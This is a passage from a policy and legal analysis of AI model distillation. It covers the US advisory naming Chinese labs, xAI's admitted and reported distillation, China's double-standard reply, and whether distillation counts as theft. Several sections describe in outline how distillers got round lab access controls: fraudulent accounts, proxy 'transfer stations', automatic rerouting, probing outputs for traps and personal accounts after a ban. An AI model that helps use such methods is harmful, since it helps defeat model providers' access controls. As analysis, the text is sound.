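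| StepFun | none published | In late 2025 and early 2026, distilled Claude and GPT-5 models for the reasoning and coding of Step 4 |
| Z.AI | none published | By mid-2026, took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning |

The agencies named Grok 4 as one of DeepSeek's targets, and so treated xAI as a victim of distillation a little over four months after Musk admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

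Parts of the advisory repeat evidence Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and prompts asking a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about large networks of fraudulent accounts. The advisory goes beyond Anthropic's reports by naming StepFun and Z.AI, covering Google's and xAI's models, and dating Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter. The agencies must have got this additional information from other companies or from their own intelligence.

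The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent, at least as SecureWorld presents it. The section describes a campaign that contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and lists Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the American models DeepSeek targeted. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before any of those four came out. Of the models on the list, only some GPT-4 variants are old enough to have contributed to the original versions. The others could have been used only for later updates or newer models. The list is therefore much better evidence of what DeepSeek did in 2025 than of how it made the original R1.

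The agencies also said that DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million it reported for training V3, is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. SecureWorld notes that they did not calculate an alternative figure.

The advisory describes the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", a hedged claim that falls short of saying the government directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the document that the state had ordered or coordinated the campaigns. The government might well know about conduct on this scale by such prominent companies, but that would be an inference from the companies' size and position, and knowledge alone would not make the distillation a state operation.

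None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. His statement did not address the specific models or dates.

### What the counts measure

Only Anthropic has published exchange counts by company, so its numbers dominate the debate. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total at "at least 44.8 million" exchanges, but its figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million, about 1% more. The gap is probably due to rounding. Anthropic's first report gave a total of "over 16 million" for three labs, which makes 44.8 million when added to the 28.8 million from June, but the separate figures for those three labs add up to 16.55 million.

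SCSP describes the counts as lower bounds that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, and CNAS thinks the true volume is probably far larger. But calling the counts lower bounds assumes that every exchange in them was part of a distillation campaign, which is difficult to establish. Anthropic says one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, but it has not published an error rate for separating the two. Some of the programming requests may also have come from engineers who wanted a program written, as xAI's engineers did before Anthropic cut off their access.

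SCSP counts almost 25,000 Alibaba accounts, and Lawfare counts more than 25,000. On either count, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A programmer who uses Claude heavily could easily send that many, so Anthropic's case depends less on the number of accounts than on evidence that they worked together. For DeepSeek, Anthropic reported identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which are hard to explain if the accounts belonged to separate customers.

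Exchanges also vary in length, so some analysts prefer to count tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that the extracted volume would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three labs.

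The labs' shares were very unequal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges amount to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set, while MiniMax's amount to at least 120 billion. An equal division would have given each lab 50 to 133 billion, or about 8 to 21 times R1's set. The comparison with R1's set therefore suggests that MiniMax could have built a very large part of its training examples from Claude's answers, but it does not support the same conclusion about DeepSeek, whose model CNAS uses for the comparison. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, which has not published a count.

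### Evidence from Chinese documents

In a November 2026 investigation carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train domestic models on the outputs of American ones, partly to make up for US restrictions on chips. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

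This evidence is independent of the accusers. Researchers who describe their own training data in a paper or patent have little reason to invent an American source for it. The documents therefore establish that Chinese developers distill American models.

They are less useful for judging the specific accusations. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that Reuters described used 10,750 examples, while Anthropic attributed more than 2,600 times as many exchanges to Alibaba. The university's researchers also published their method, whereas the companies in the advisory are accused of concealing theirs. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), a summary of the investigation, describes the student models as smaller AI systems and notes that it is uncertain how common the practice is.

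A few people in the Chinese industry have also spoken about distillation. CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS takes "shortcuts" to mean distillation, though the quoted sentence does not mention it. CNAS also cites an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. ByteDance is not one of the six companies in the advisory.

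## Whether xAI and the Chinese labs did the same thing

xAI and the Chinese labs used the same technique, apparently without the permission of the companies whose models they distilled. It is hard to take the comparison further on the strength of Musk's testimony, because he didn't explain how xAI got OpenAI's outputs or how many it used. xAI's reported use of Claude resembles the Chinese labs' alleged conduct more closely, but Musk has not admitted to that.

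### The two cases side by side

WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* gives the clearest account of the exchange in court. OpenAI's lawyer first asked Musk what distillation was, and Musk said it meant using "one AI model to train another AI model". Asked next whether xAI had done that with OpenAI, he answered "partly", so by his own definition he was admitting that xAI had used OpenAI's models for training. His remark about validation came later, in answer to the broader question of whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology "in any way".

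The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes several ways the Chinese labs reached American models. Some requests went through the American companies' own APIs or through cloud providers. Others went through aggregators that obscure the user's details, or through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies also say the Chinese labs bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

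| Feature | xAI and OpenAI's models | xAI and Claude | The six Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the claim | Sworn admission | Press reports citing six unnamed people | Allegations by American labs and agencies, which the Chinese government rejects |
| Technique | Distillation; form unknown | Training on Claude's outputs | Training on answers and reasoning; grading |
| Permission | Apparently none | None for training; Anthropic withdrew all access in January 2026 | None, according to the American labs |
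| Means of access | Unknown | Official access, then personal accounts and Blackbox AI | APIs, cloud providers, intermediaries, shared subscriptions |
| Deception | Unknown | Reported after January 2026 | Alleged use of fraudulent accounts and disguised origins |
| Scale | Unknown | Several months; volume unknown | Over 45 million Claude exchanges by four labs, on Anthropic's counts |
| Abilities sought | Unknown | Programming | Reasoning, programming, tool use and others |
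| Release of the student's weights | Unknown | None reported | Several models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Jurisdiction | United States | United States | China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models |

Musk's admission is too vague to show whether xAI behaved as the Chinese labs allegedly did or behaved better. "Unknown" in the second column therefore does not mean "small" or "honest".

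xAI's engineers reportedly used their own accounts and one intermediary to reach Claude. The agencies accuse the Chinese companies of using more elaborate methods, including software that automatically switches to another route when an American lab blocks one. They also say the companies check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, since a lab that suspects distillation can set traps in its output. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) mentions earlier defences of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A company that tests for such traps expects the lab to object. xAI's engineers would also have known that Anthropic objected, because it had just cut them off, but nobody has reported that they built a system to evade detection.

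Regional rules complicate the comparison, because they meant that a Chinese lab, unlike xAI, had to hide its identity even for uses that the terms allowed an American customer. This explains only some of the concealment. Even with a legitimate account, a Chinese lab would have been forbidden to train a competing model, so it would have had to hide its purpose or risk losing the account. xAI's reported behaviour after January supports this, since its engineers turned to less visible routes once Anthropic had refused them, even though no regional rule barred xAI.

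SCSP cautions that using a transfer station does not by itself prove distillation, since these services have many kinds of customers. The same caution applies to xAI's use of Blackbox.

Releasing a model's weights changes the consequences of distillation, but not how honestly the lab obtained the answers. If xAI trained a closed model on Claude's answers, the benefit stayed mainly with xAI and its customers. When Moonshot releases a model's weights, anyone can build on whatever the model learned from Claude or GPT, and Anthropic and OpenAI cannot undo the release.

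### A million answers, obtained four ways

Suppose a developer trains a competing chatbot on a million answers from a frontier model. The developer could get those same answers in four different ways, and the chatbot would be identical each time.

If a developer buys a licence to train on a frontier model's outputs, the frontier lab has no complaint, since it agreed to help a competitor and was presumably paid. But the licence doesn't protect other people if the new chatbot gives dangerous advice, and they could reasonably blame the lab as well as the developer.

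Or the developer might be a paying customer whose contract forbids the training. By training anyway, it breaks a promise, and if it planned to do so when it accepted the terms, it was also insincere. But the lab received its usual fee and knows who the customer is. Once the lab discovers the training, it can close the account and sue.

A developer that uses false accounts breaks the same promise and also prevents the lab from enforcing it. At the average in Anthropic's February report, about 690 exchanges per account, a million answers would take about 1,450 accounts. The lab cannot refuse a competitor it doesn't recognise, and closing one account achieves little while the others keep working, so it first has to discover which accounts belong together.

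Finally, the developer might collect answers that other people got from the chatbot and posted online. Unless it arranged for those people to collect them, the developer promised the lab nothing and deceived nobody. The lab still faces the same new competitor, but if it objects to this too, it must be claiming some right over the answers themselves. That is a claim about theft and needs a separate argument.

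SCSP calls authorisation the key distinction, but then describes its concern as extraction by deception or by getting around access controls. These are different tests, because a paying customer can lack authorisation to train on a model's outputs even though the lab knows exactly who the customer is. Authorisation is enough to decide whether a developer broke a contract, but the US government's charge of adversarial distillation also requires deception or evasion.

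It also needs scale, because a larger volume can do more damage and makes innocent explanations less likely, since a curious researcher might open two accounts but not 1,450. Scale alone doesn't determine whether the lab was wronged. Using false accounts to get even a thousand answers would involve deceit, but getting a hundred million under licence would wrong nobody at the lab.

xAI's use of OpenAI's models could fit any of the three ways that lack a licence. The paying customer is the simplest explanation, because xAI had no obvious need to hide, but nothing in the testimony rules out false accounts or answers collected from the web.

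Until January 2026, xAI's reported use of Claude put it in the position of the paying customer. After that, if it kept training, it was closer to the developer with false accounts. "False" is too strong for an engineer's personal account, which may carry a real name, but using one for xAI misled Anthropic about who would benefit and got around a block that xAI knew about. WinBuzzer calls the continued training an allegation and notes that the troubles inside xAI's coding team don't prove it.

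DeepSeek's alleged conduct belongs in the same category as using false accounts, although its models may have learned partly from ChatGPT output that other people had posted online. The alleged volume is less striking, since Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is about 15% of the million in the example, while its counts for Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba are between 3 and 29 times the million.

If the reports about Claude are accurate, xAI did the same kind of thing that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of, though nobody has disclosed the scale. Musk's admission in court establishes only that xAI distilled OpenAI's models without authorisation, which a developer can do as a paying customer or through false accounts.

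### American companies that build on Chinese models

Prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open-weight models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. If those models were distilled from American ones, the developers are using capabilities that another company may have taken from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cursor, the American programming tool through which xAI once used Claude, built its model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2 and improved it with a lot of reinforcement learning, according to *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026). The US agencies say Moonshot distilled OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2. If they are right, some of Composer's ability may have come from OpenAI through Moonshot.

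Cursor, whose own model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's, is also connected to Musk. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* says SpaceX, which owns xAI, was in the process of acquiring Cursor in the summer of 2026. Cursor was then developing Grok Bot, an AI agent for SpaceX.

Cursor used weights that Moonshot had released for others to build on, and it didn't need to send OpenAI any prompts to do so. In that respect it resembles the developer who collects published answers. But OpenAI lets people own the ChatGPT conversations they post, whereas Moonshot allegedly obtained its training data in breach of OpenAI's terms. If that breach taints the model, whether Cursor did anything wrong may depend on what it knew. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude in February 2026, but the agencies did not publish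 their claim about GPT-4o and Kimi K2 until September, at least two months after Composer 2.5 came out.

There is also no published estimate of how much GPT-4o contributed to Kimi K2. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on a lot of other material, and Cursor then trained it further to make Composer, so OpenAI's contribution to Composer could be substantial or negligible. Cursor was meanwhile training a successor from scratch, with 10 to 20 times as much computing power, supplied by xAI. Training from scratch ends Cursor's dependence on Moonshot's weights, but a model trained this way can still be distilled from another one.

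American developers also train their models on the output of Chinese ones. Nvidia has described training its Llama-Nemotron models on answers from DeepSeek's R1. This is distillation in the full sense, but DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it. Nvidia is therefore like the licensed developer in the example above, even if R1 itself was developed partly through unauthorised distillation.

### The charge of a double standard

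China's government had complained about American double standards before the September advisory. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It added that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to China's open models.

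The ministry made the argument at greater length on 9 September, the day after the advisory. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) calls distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and calls the American position "a textbook example of double standards". It argues that China lets companies worldwide use its open models, and that American companies disclose in their own research reports that they distill these models extensively, yet the US government describes the same practice by Chinese companies as an attack.

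The ministry also objected to security agencies' involvement, saying they were tying the interests of particular companies to national security. It accused some American labs of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions, and suspected Washington of endorsing them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies, but offered to discuss the matter in a planned dialogue between the two governments.

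Neither statement mentions Musk or xAI. This is surprising, because Musk's testimony supports the charge better than the ministry's own example does. American companies that distill open Chinese models usually have the owners' permission, while the Chinese companies are accused of distilling models whose owners forbid it. xAI also appears to have distilled a model whose owner forbade it.

The ministry might reply that the difference in permission is the problem, because Chinese companies share their models and American companies do not. That is a reasonable argument for changing the American labs' terms, but ignoring those terms is still different from complying with DeepSeek's.

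The Chinese position also combines a denial with a defence. The ministry said in July that the allegations "lack any actual evidence", in the translation by CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre, and in September that they had no factual basis. The Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The ministry can consistently deny a large, deceptive campaign while defending ordinary distillation, and its quotation marks around "industrial-scale" suggest that it meant to do so. But it never explained what the Chinese companies had done.

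In July the ministry argued that Chinese models come out at nearly the same time as the American ones they supposedly copy, and that some already lead in certain capabilities. Neither point is strong evidence against distillation. A developer can build most of a model itself and train it on a rival's answers in the last few weeks of development. A short gap makes it less likely that the whole model depended on the newest American release, but the developer may also have distilled earlier releases. A lead in one skill suggests that the developer did its own work on that skill, but it may still have distilled American models for others.

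In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the agencies provided no evidence. They are right that the agencies mostly assert their findings, at least in the advisory's summary. But the complaint is about proof, so its merit doesn't depend on whether any American company has distilled a model.

### The replies, and what hypocrisy can prove

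American officials can reply that they object to deception and scale, not to distillation itself, which the advisory's first paragraph calls "a legitimate and useful technique". This answers the argument that everyone distills, because not everyone uses thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also commits the officials to judging American companies by the same standard. If xAI got around Anthropic's block to keep training on Claude, it did part of what they condemn, and they would need to find out the scale before saying its conduct was different.

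They can also answer that one company's misconduct does not excuse another's. That is plainly true if the terms are fair and most companies follow them. The argument is weaker if Musk was right that AI companies generally distill one another, since a company may feel less bound by a rule its competitors ignore. But even if many companies ignore the training ban, that would at most excuse a paying customer who breaks it. It would not excuse the use of false accounts unless that was also normal, and Musk did not say it was.

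OpenAI and Anthropic's best answer to a charge of hypocrisy is that they made the accusations, but it was their competitor xAI that admitted to distilling. In Musk's account, OpenAI was the injured party, and its lawyer raised the subject. Anthropic cut off xAI a month before it accused the three Chinese labs, and Nikita Bier, who runs product at Musk's social network X, responded that it was "time to ban Anthropic from X", according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude*.

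Anthropic had also withdrawn OpenAI's API access in 2025. OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5, and minimaxir's summary in *Anthropic Cuts Off OpenAI's Access to Claude Over Terms Violation* quotes Anthropic as calling this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI objects to others breaking its terms but has reportedly broken a rival's, though it was not accused of distilling Claude. The episode counts in Anthropic's favour, because Anthropic enforced its rules against American companies before it complained publicly about Chinese ones.

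Anthropic's later dealings with Musk's company are more awkward. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. In October 2026, Musk said that Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). A company that reportedly evaded Anthropic's block can apparently become its business partner, while Chinese companies remain excluded whatever they do. Anthropic may have good reasons for its regional policy, but distillation can't be the only one. Permission to run Claude inside Grok Bot would still not be permission to train Grok on Claude's answers.

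That the accusers and the company that admitted distilling are different parties is a weaker defense of the US government, which is the ministry's actual target. The government has authority over xAI but has accused only foreign companies, and its September advisory treats xAI as a victim. This difference is partly justified because OpenAI and Anthropic can sue xAI in an American court but would find it much harder to get a remedy from a company in Hangzhou or Beijing, so they need the government's help more there. That could explain why agencies publish warnings about Chinese labs first, but not why they would treat the same conduct as theft in one case and as a private contract dispute in the other.

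A charge of hypocrisy doesn't make the accusation false or the conduct acceptable. Whether MiniMax ran thousands of fraudulent accounts has to be judged from Anthropic's records, and nothing Musk said in Oakland changes them. If distilling a rival's model by deception is wrong, it is also wrong when an American company does it.

If Washington ignored proven deception by xAI while punishing it in Chinese companies, outsiders would have reason to doubt its stated motive, because the difference would suggest that it cared mainly about American advantage. Motive matters here because much of the evidence against the Chinese labs is unpublished, and outsiders must decide how far to trust the government's account. The unequal treatment would also weaken the case for penalties based on a general rule against deceptive distillation, since the US would not be applying that rule to xAI. It would not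 weaken a national-security argument, provided officials made that argument openly, because concerns about China's military do not depend on whether xAI behaved any better.

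## Whether distillation is theft

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other American officials call the Chinese labs' distillation intellectual property theft. If distilling a rival's model without permission is theft in itself, then xAI stole from OpenAI too. If the theft was in using false accounts, Musk's testimony doesn't settle whether xAI committed it.

The argument that distillation is theft has four premises:

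1. A model's outputs carry something that belongs to the lab.
2. A developer who trains a rival model on those outputs takes that thing.
3. The lab did not consent, or the developer got the outputs by improper means.
4. Taking what belongs to someone else in either of these ways is theft.

The terms of service make it fairly easy to show that the labs did not consent to distillation, so most of the disagreement is about what a lab owns and whether training on its models' outputs takes it.

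A thief usually leaves the owner without the stolen thing, but OpenAI still had its models after xAI distilled them. The Supreme Court relied on a similar difference in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), when it held that bootleg Elvis Presley records infringed copyright but were not stolen goods under a federal law on transporting stolen property. Under the Economic Espionage Act, however, someone who copies a trade secret without authorisation can be guilty of "theft of trade secrets" even if the owner keeps the original. Whether distillation is theft in American law therefore depends mainly on whether the distiller acquires a trade secret.

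### Copyright

American copyright requires a human author, which is an obstacle to a lab's most obvious claim, that it owns the text its model writes. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. According to the law firm Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the Office found in January 2025 that a user's prompt is generally not enough human contribution for copyright, and it rejected arguments that the law had to change to counter foreign distillation.

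An ordinary ChatGPT answer therefore probably has no copyright owner. Even if it had one, the owner would not be OpenAI, which lets its customers own the output.

The cost of building the model doesn't help the labs either. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy a telephone company's listings because copyright rewards originality, not effort. An older decision, *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), is closer to OpenAI's complaint about free-riding. The Court stopped a news agency from selling a competitor's fresh reports because the agency was profiting from work it hadn't done. But federal courts no longer apply that rule as general law, and the states that kept it mostly confine it to time-sensitive news.

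The closest American decision on training a competing product is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The ABA Journal reported that Westlaw refused to license them to Ross because it was a competitor. Ross then had another company write about 25,000 training memos, whose writers used thousands of the headnotes to frame their questions.

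On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) found that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires. She also found that Ross's copying was not fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without a licence, because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

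If copyright covered Claude's answers, a company that trained a rival chatbot on them would be in much the same position as Ross, since it would have used a competitor's material to build a substitute for the competitor's product. But if nobody owns the answers, there is no infringement, and the distiller doesn't need a fair use defence. Thomson Reuters could sue Ross because human editors had written the headnotes.

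Patent law does not fit distillation any better. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that distillation does not by itself copy a patented method and that the labs have not claimed it infringes their patents.

### Trade secrets

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A model's parameters easily qualify. Toner told the Senate that those of a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes, which a thief would have to copy from the lab's systems. She also mentioned Linwei Ding, who took large volumes of confidential information from Google while working there and in January 2026 became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under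 the Economic Espionage Act. A distiller receives only answers that the model gives to its customers, and takes no such files.

Sokhansanj thinks this defeats most trade-secret claims, because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. A lab could reply that the secret is everything the model has learned, not any single answer. It could argue that it lets customers use this knowledge but never hands it over, and that a competitor could learn it only from a huge number of prompts.

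Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the best precedent for that reply is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a public life-insurance website. Each quote was public, but the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that collecting so many by machine could be an improper way to acquire the database behind them. Tishler can easily imagine a court extending this to adversarial distillation, but Sokhansanj cannot, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

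Sokhansanj has the better argument about ordinary answers. Someone who collects enough insurance quotes will reproduce a large part of the underlying database, because each quote is built from its entries. A language model has no stored table of answers to copy. A student model trained on millions of Claude's answers ends up with different parameters and learns to behave like Claude on similar prompts. To call that misappropriation, a court would have to treat an ability, such as writing good code, as secret information. A lab that sells that ability to the public would struggle to show that it had kept the ability secret.

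Toner told the senators that distillation might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. That data is secret, but a lab would have to show that its model's answers revealed it.

The labs also have a stronger claim over reasoning traces they hide from customers. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could get these traces in full, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of it. In September, Anthropic accused an Alibaba operation of using 151 million exchanges, more than five times the number in its June letter, to target Claude's step-by-step reasoning, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of a Hacker News report. A distiller who targets hidden reasoning may get only a reconstruction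 of it, but the Economic Espionage Act also punishes attempts, so a prosecutor might not need to prove that Alibaba succeeded.

Even if a lab has a trade secret, a competitor may legally learn it by proper means. The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering, such as buying a product and studying how it works. It lists misrepresentation as an improper means, along with bribery and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. A developer that lies about its identity to get an account therefore has a weak argument that it was only reverse engineering.

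A paying customer who ignores the training ban has a better defence to a trade-secret claim. The customer has broken a promise not to compete, but OpenAI doesn't require customers to keep ChatGPT's answers secret. This would probably be xAI's best defence if it used OpenAI's API in its own name. However, Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking such terms turns reverse engineering into misappropriation.

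Companies that build on a distilled model are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired the secret improperly. Ignorance was an easy defence when few people had heard of distillation, but the American agencies have now published a list of models they believe Chinese labs distilled.

### Contract

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because a lab can bring it without owning its model's answers. The lab has to show only that a customer agreed not to train a competing model on those answers, trained one anyway, and caused the lab a loss.

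A claim for breach of contract applies only to people who accepted the contract, which is one of the limits Guan identifies in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*. It may therefore not cover a developer that only collected answers posted online. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds that the lab must prove who acted, which account they used and what measurable harm they caused, which is difficult when a distiller spreads its requests across many accounts.

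Harm may be the hardest part to prove. If the distiller paid for every answer, the lab's loss is the customers who later choose the competing chatbot. The lab would have to show how many of them left because of the distillation rather than the competitor's own engineering. A court could instead order the distiller to stop, but the distiller may have finished training by then.

A breach of contract is also not theft. A tenant who breaks a lease by subletting a flat hasn't stolen the flat. Sokhansanj warns that if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, there would be no limit to what the word covers.

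The labs' terms might not be fully enforceable. Contract claims arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act pre-empts (overrides) state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a website that transcribed song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that the Copyright Act pre-empted its contract claim. Two years later, a federal judge in San Francisco used similar reasoning against Musk's social network, X, which had sued the company Bright Data for scraping its users' public posts.

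OpenAI would be in a similar position to Genius and X, because it would be trying to control the use of text whose copyright it does not own. But it has two good replies. The first is that its customers agree to a specific limit in return for a service. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that barred buyers of a telephone database from using it commercially, reasoning that a contract binds only the parties to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. The second reply is that pre-emption covers only the kinds of work that copyright law deals with. A court might decide that text without a human author falls outside it, in which case the labs' lack of copyright would keep their contracts from being pre-empted.

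### Computer access and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Sokhansanj concludes that a customer who only breaks a lab's terms generally does not violate the Act either.

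Getting around a block is more serious. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the company Power collected Facebook users' data with their permission. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Power violated the Act by continuing after the letter, though breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough on its own. Sokhansanj cites the more recent *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to extract protected records.

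xAI's reported use of Claude after January 2026 resembles Power's conduct. If Anthropic made it clear that xAI as a company had lost its access, engineers who then reached Claude for xAI through personal accounts or Blackbox AI may have violated the Act. Anthropic would not need to prove that they trained a model on the answers, which is the weakest part of the reporting.

The claim against the Chinese labs is stronger if Anthropic's account is accurate. Anthropic offers no commercial access in China, so a lab there that opened accounts under false names never had permission. A company suing under the Act usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses, but the cost of investigating the intrusion can count toward that.

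Lies about identity might also be fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor who had lied to win painting work, even though he meant to do the work and did it. A distiller who uses a false name therefore can't escape a fraud charge by paying full price. But federal fraud law covers only schemes to get money or property. Unlike Kousisis, a distiller obtains answers rather than money, so prosecutors would again have to show that the answers, or the computing service that produced them, were the lab's property.

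Some of the alleged conduct is theft by any definition. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic found that the Chinese campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. Whoever used the cards stole money from the cardholders, their banks or Anthropic. That would be illegal whatever they used Claude for, so it doesn't show that they also stole Claude's abilities.

The labs therefore have much stronger legal claims about how a distiller got the answers than about what it did with them afterwards. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) likewise finds that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access. Training on a rival's answers is not theft, at least under current law. xAI probably breached its contract with OpenAI, and the Chinese labs' alleged conduct towards Anthropic may amount to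 unauthorised access or fraud.

### Musk's admission and the missing lawsuits

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab is publicly known to have sued anyone for distilling its models. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it accused the three Chinese labs in February. None has come to light since. The closest case Sokhansanj found was a trade-secret suit over jailbreaking, which the parties settled before a court ruled on the claim.

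Sarah Tishler told The New York Times that conduct outside the United States would be "very challenging" to address through an American court, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. That difficulty applies to the Chinese labs, but xAI is an American company, and Musk has admitted under oath that it distilled OpenAI's models.

Most plaintiffs would struggle to prove what Musk admitted, that the defendant trained its model on the answers from theirs. A company accused of distillation can say that it used the rival's model only to test its own, and Tishler notes that testing and distillation look alike from outside, since both produce large numbers of structured prompts. Because of Musk's admission, OpenAI has better evidence of training against xAI than it has published against DeepSeek.

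Musk's testimony doesn't strengthen the claim that OpenAI owns what xAI learned. It could even weaken a trade-secret claim, because if AI companies generally distill one another's models, the abilities they learn this way look less like secrets and more like things a competitor can easily find out. xAI could also use industry custom to argue about what the contract means, since courts consult custom when a term is unclear and OpenAI's terms don't define "compete". But custom can't override a clear ban, and Grok competes with ChatGPT in any ordinary sense of the word. xAI has itself forbidden customers to distill its models. If Musk is right, AI companies customarily prohibit distillation but do it to each other anyway. That custom doesn't amount to consent, and it wouldn't excuse the use of false accounts.

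OpenAI has not explained why it hasn't sued xAI. NeuronFeed's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Trained Grok Using OpenAI Models* reports that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the admission. The company is willing to litigate in other cases. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI told a court that a former employee had taken confidential files to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. Taking files is easier to sue over than distillation, because a plaintiff can identify the files and show that they were secret.

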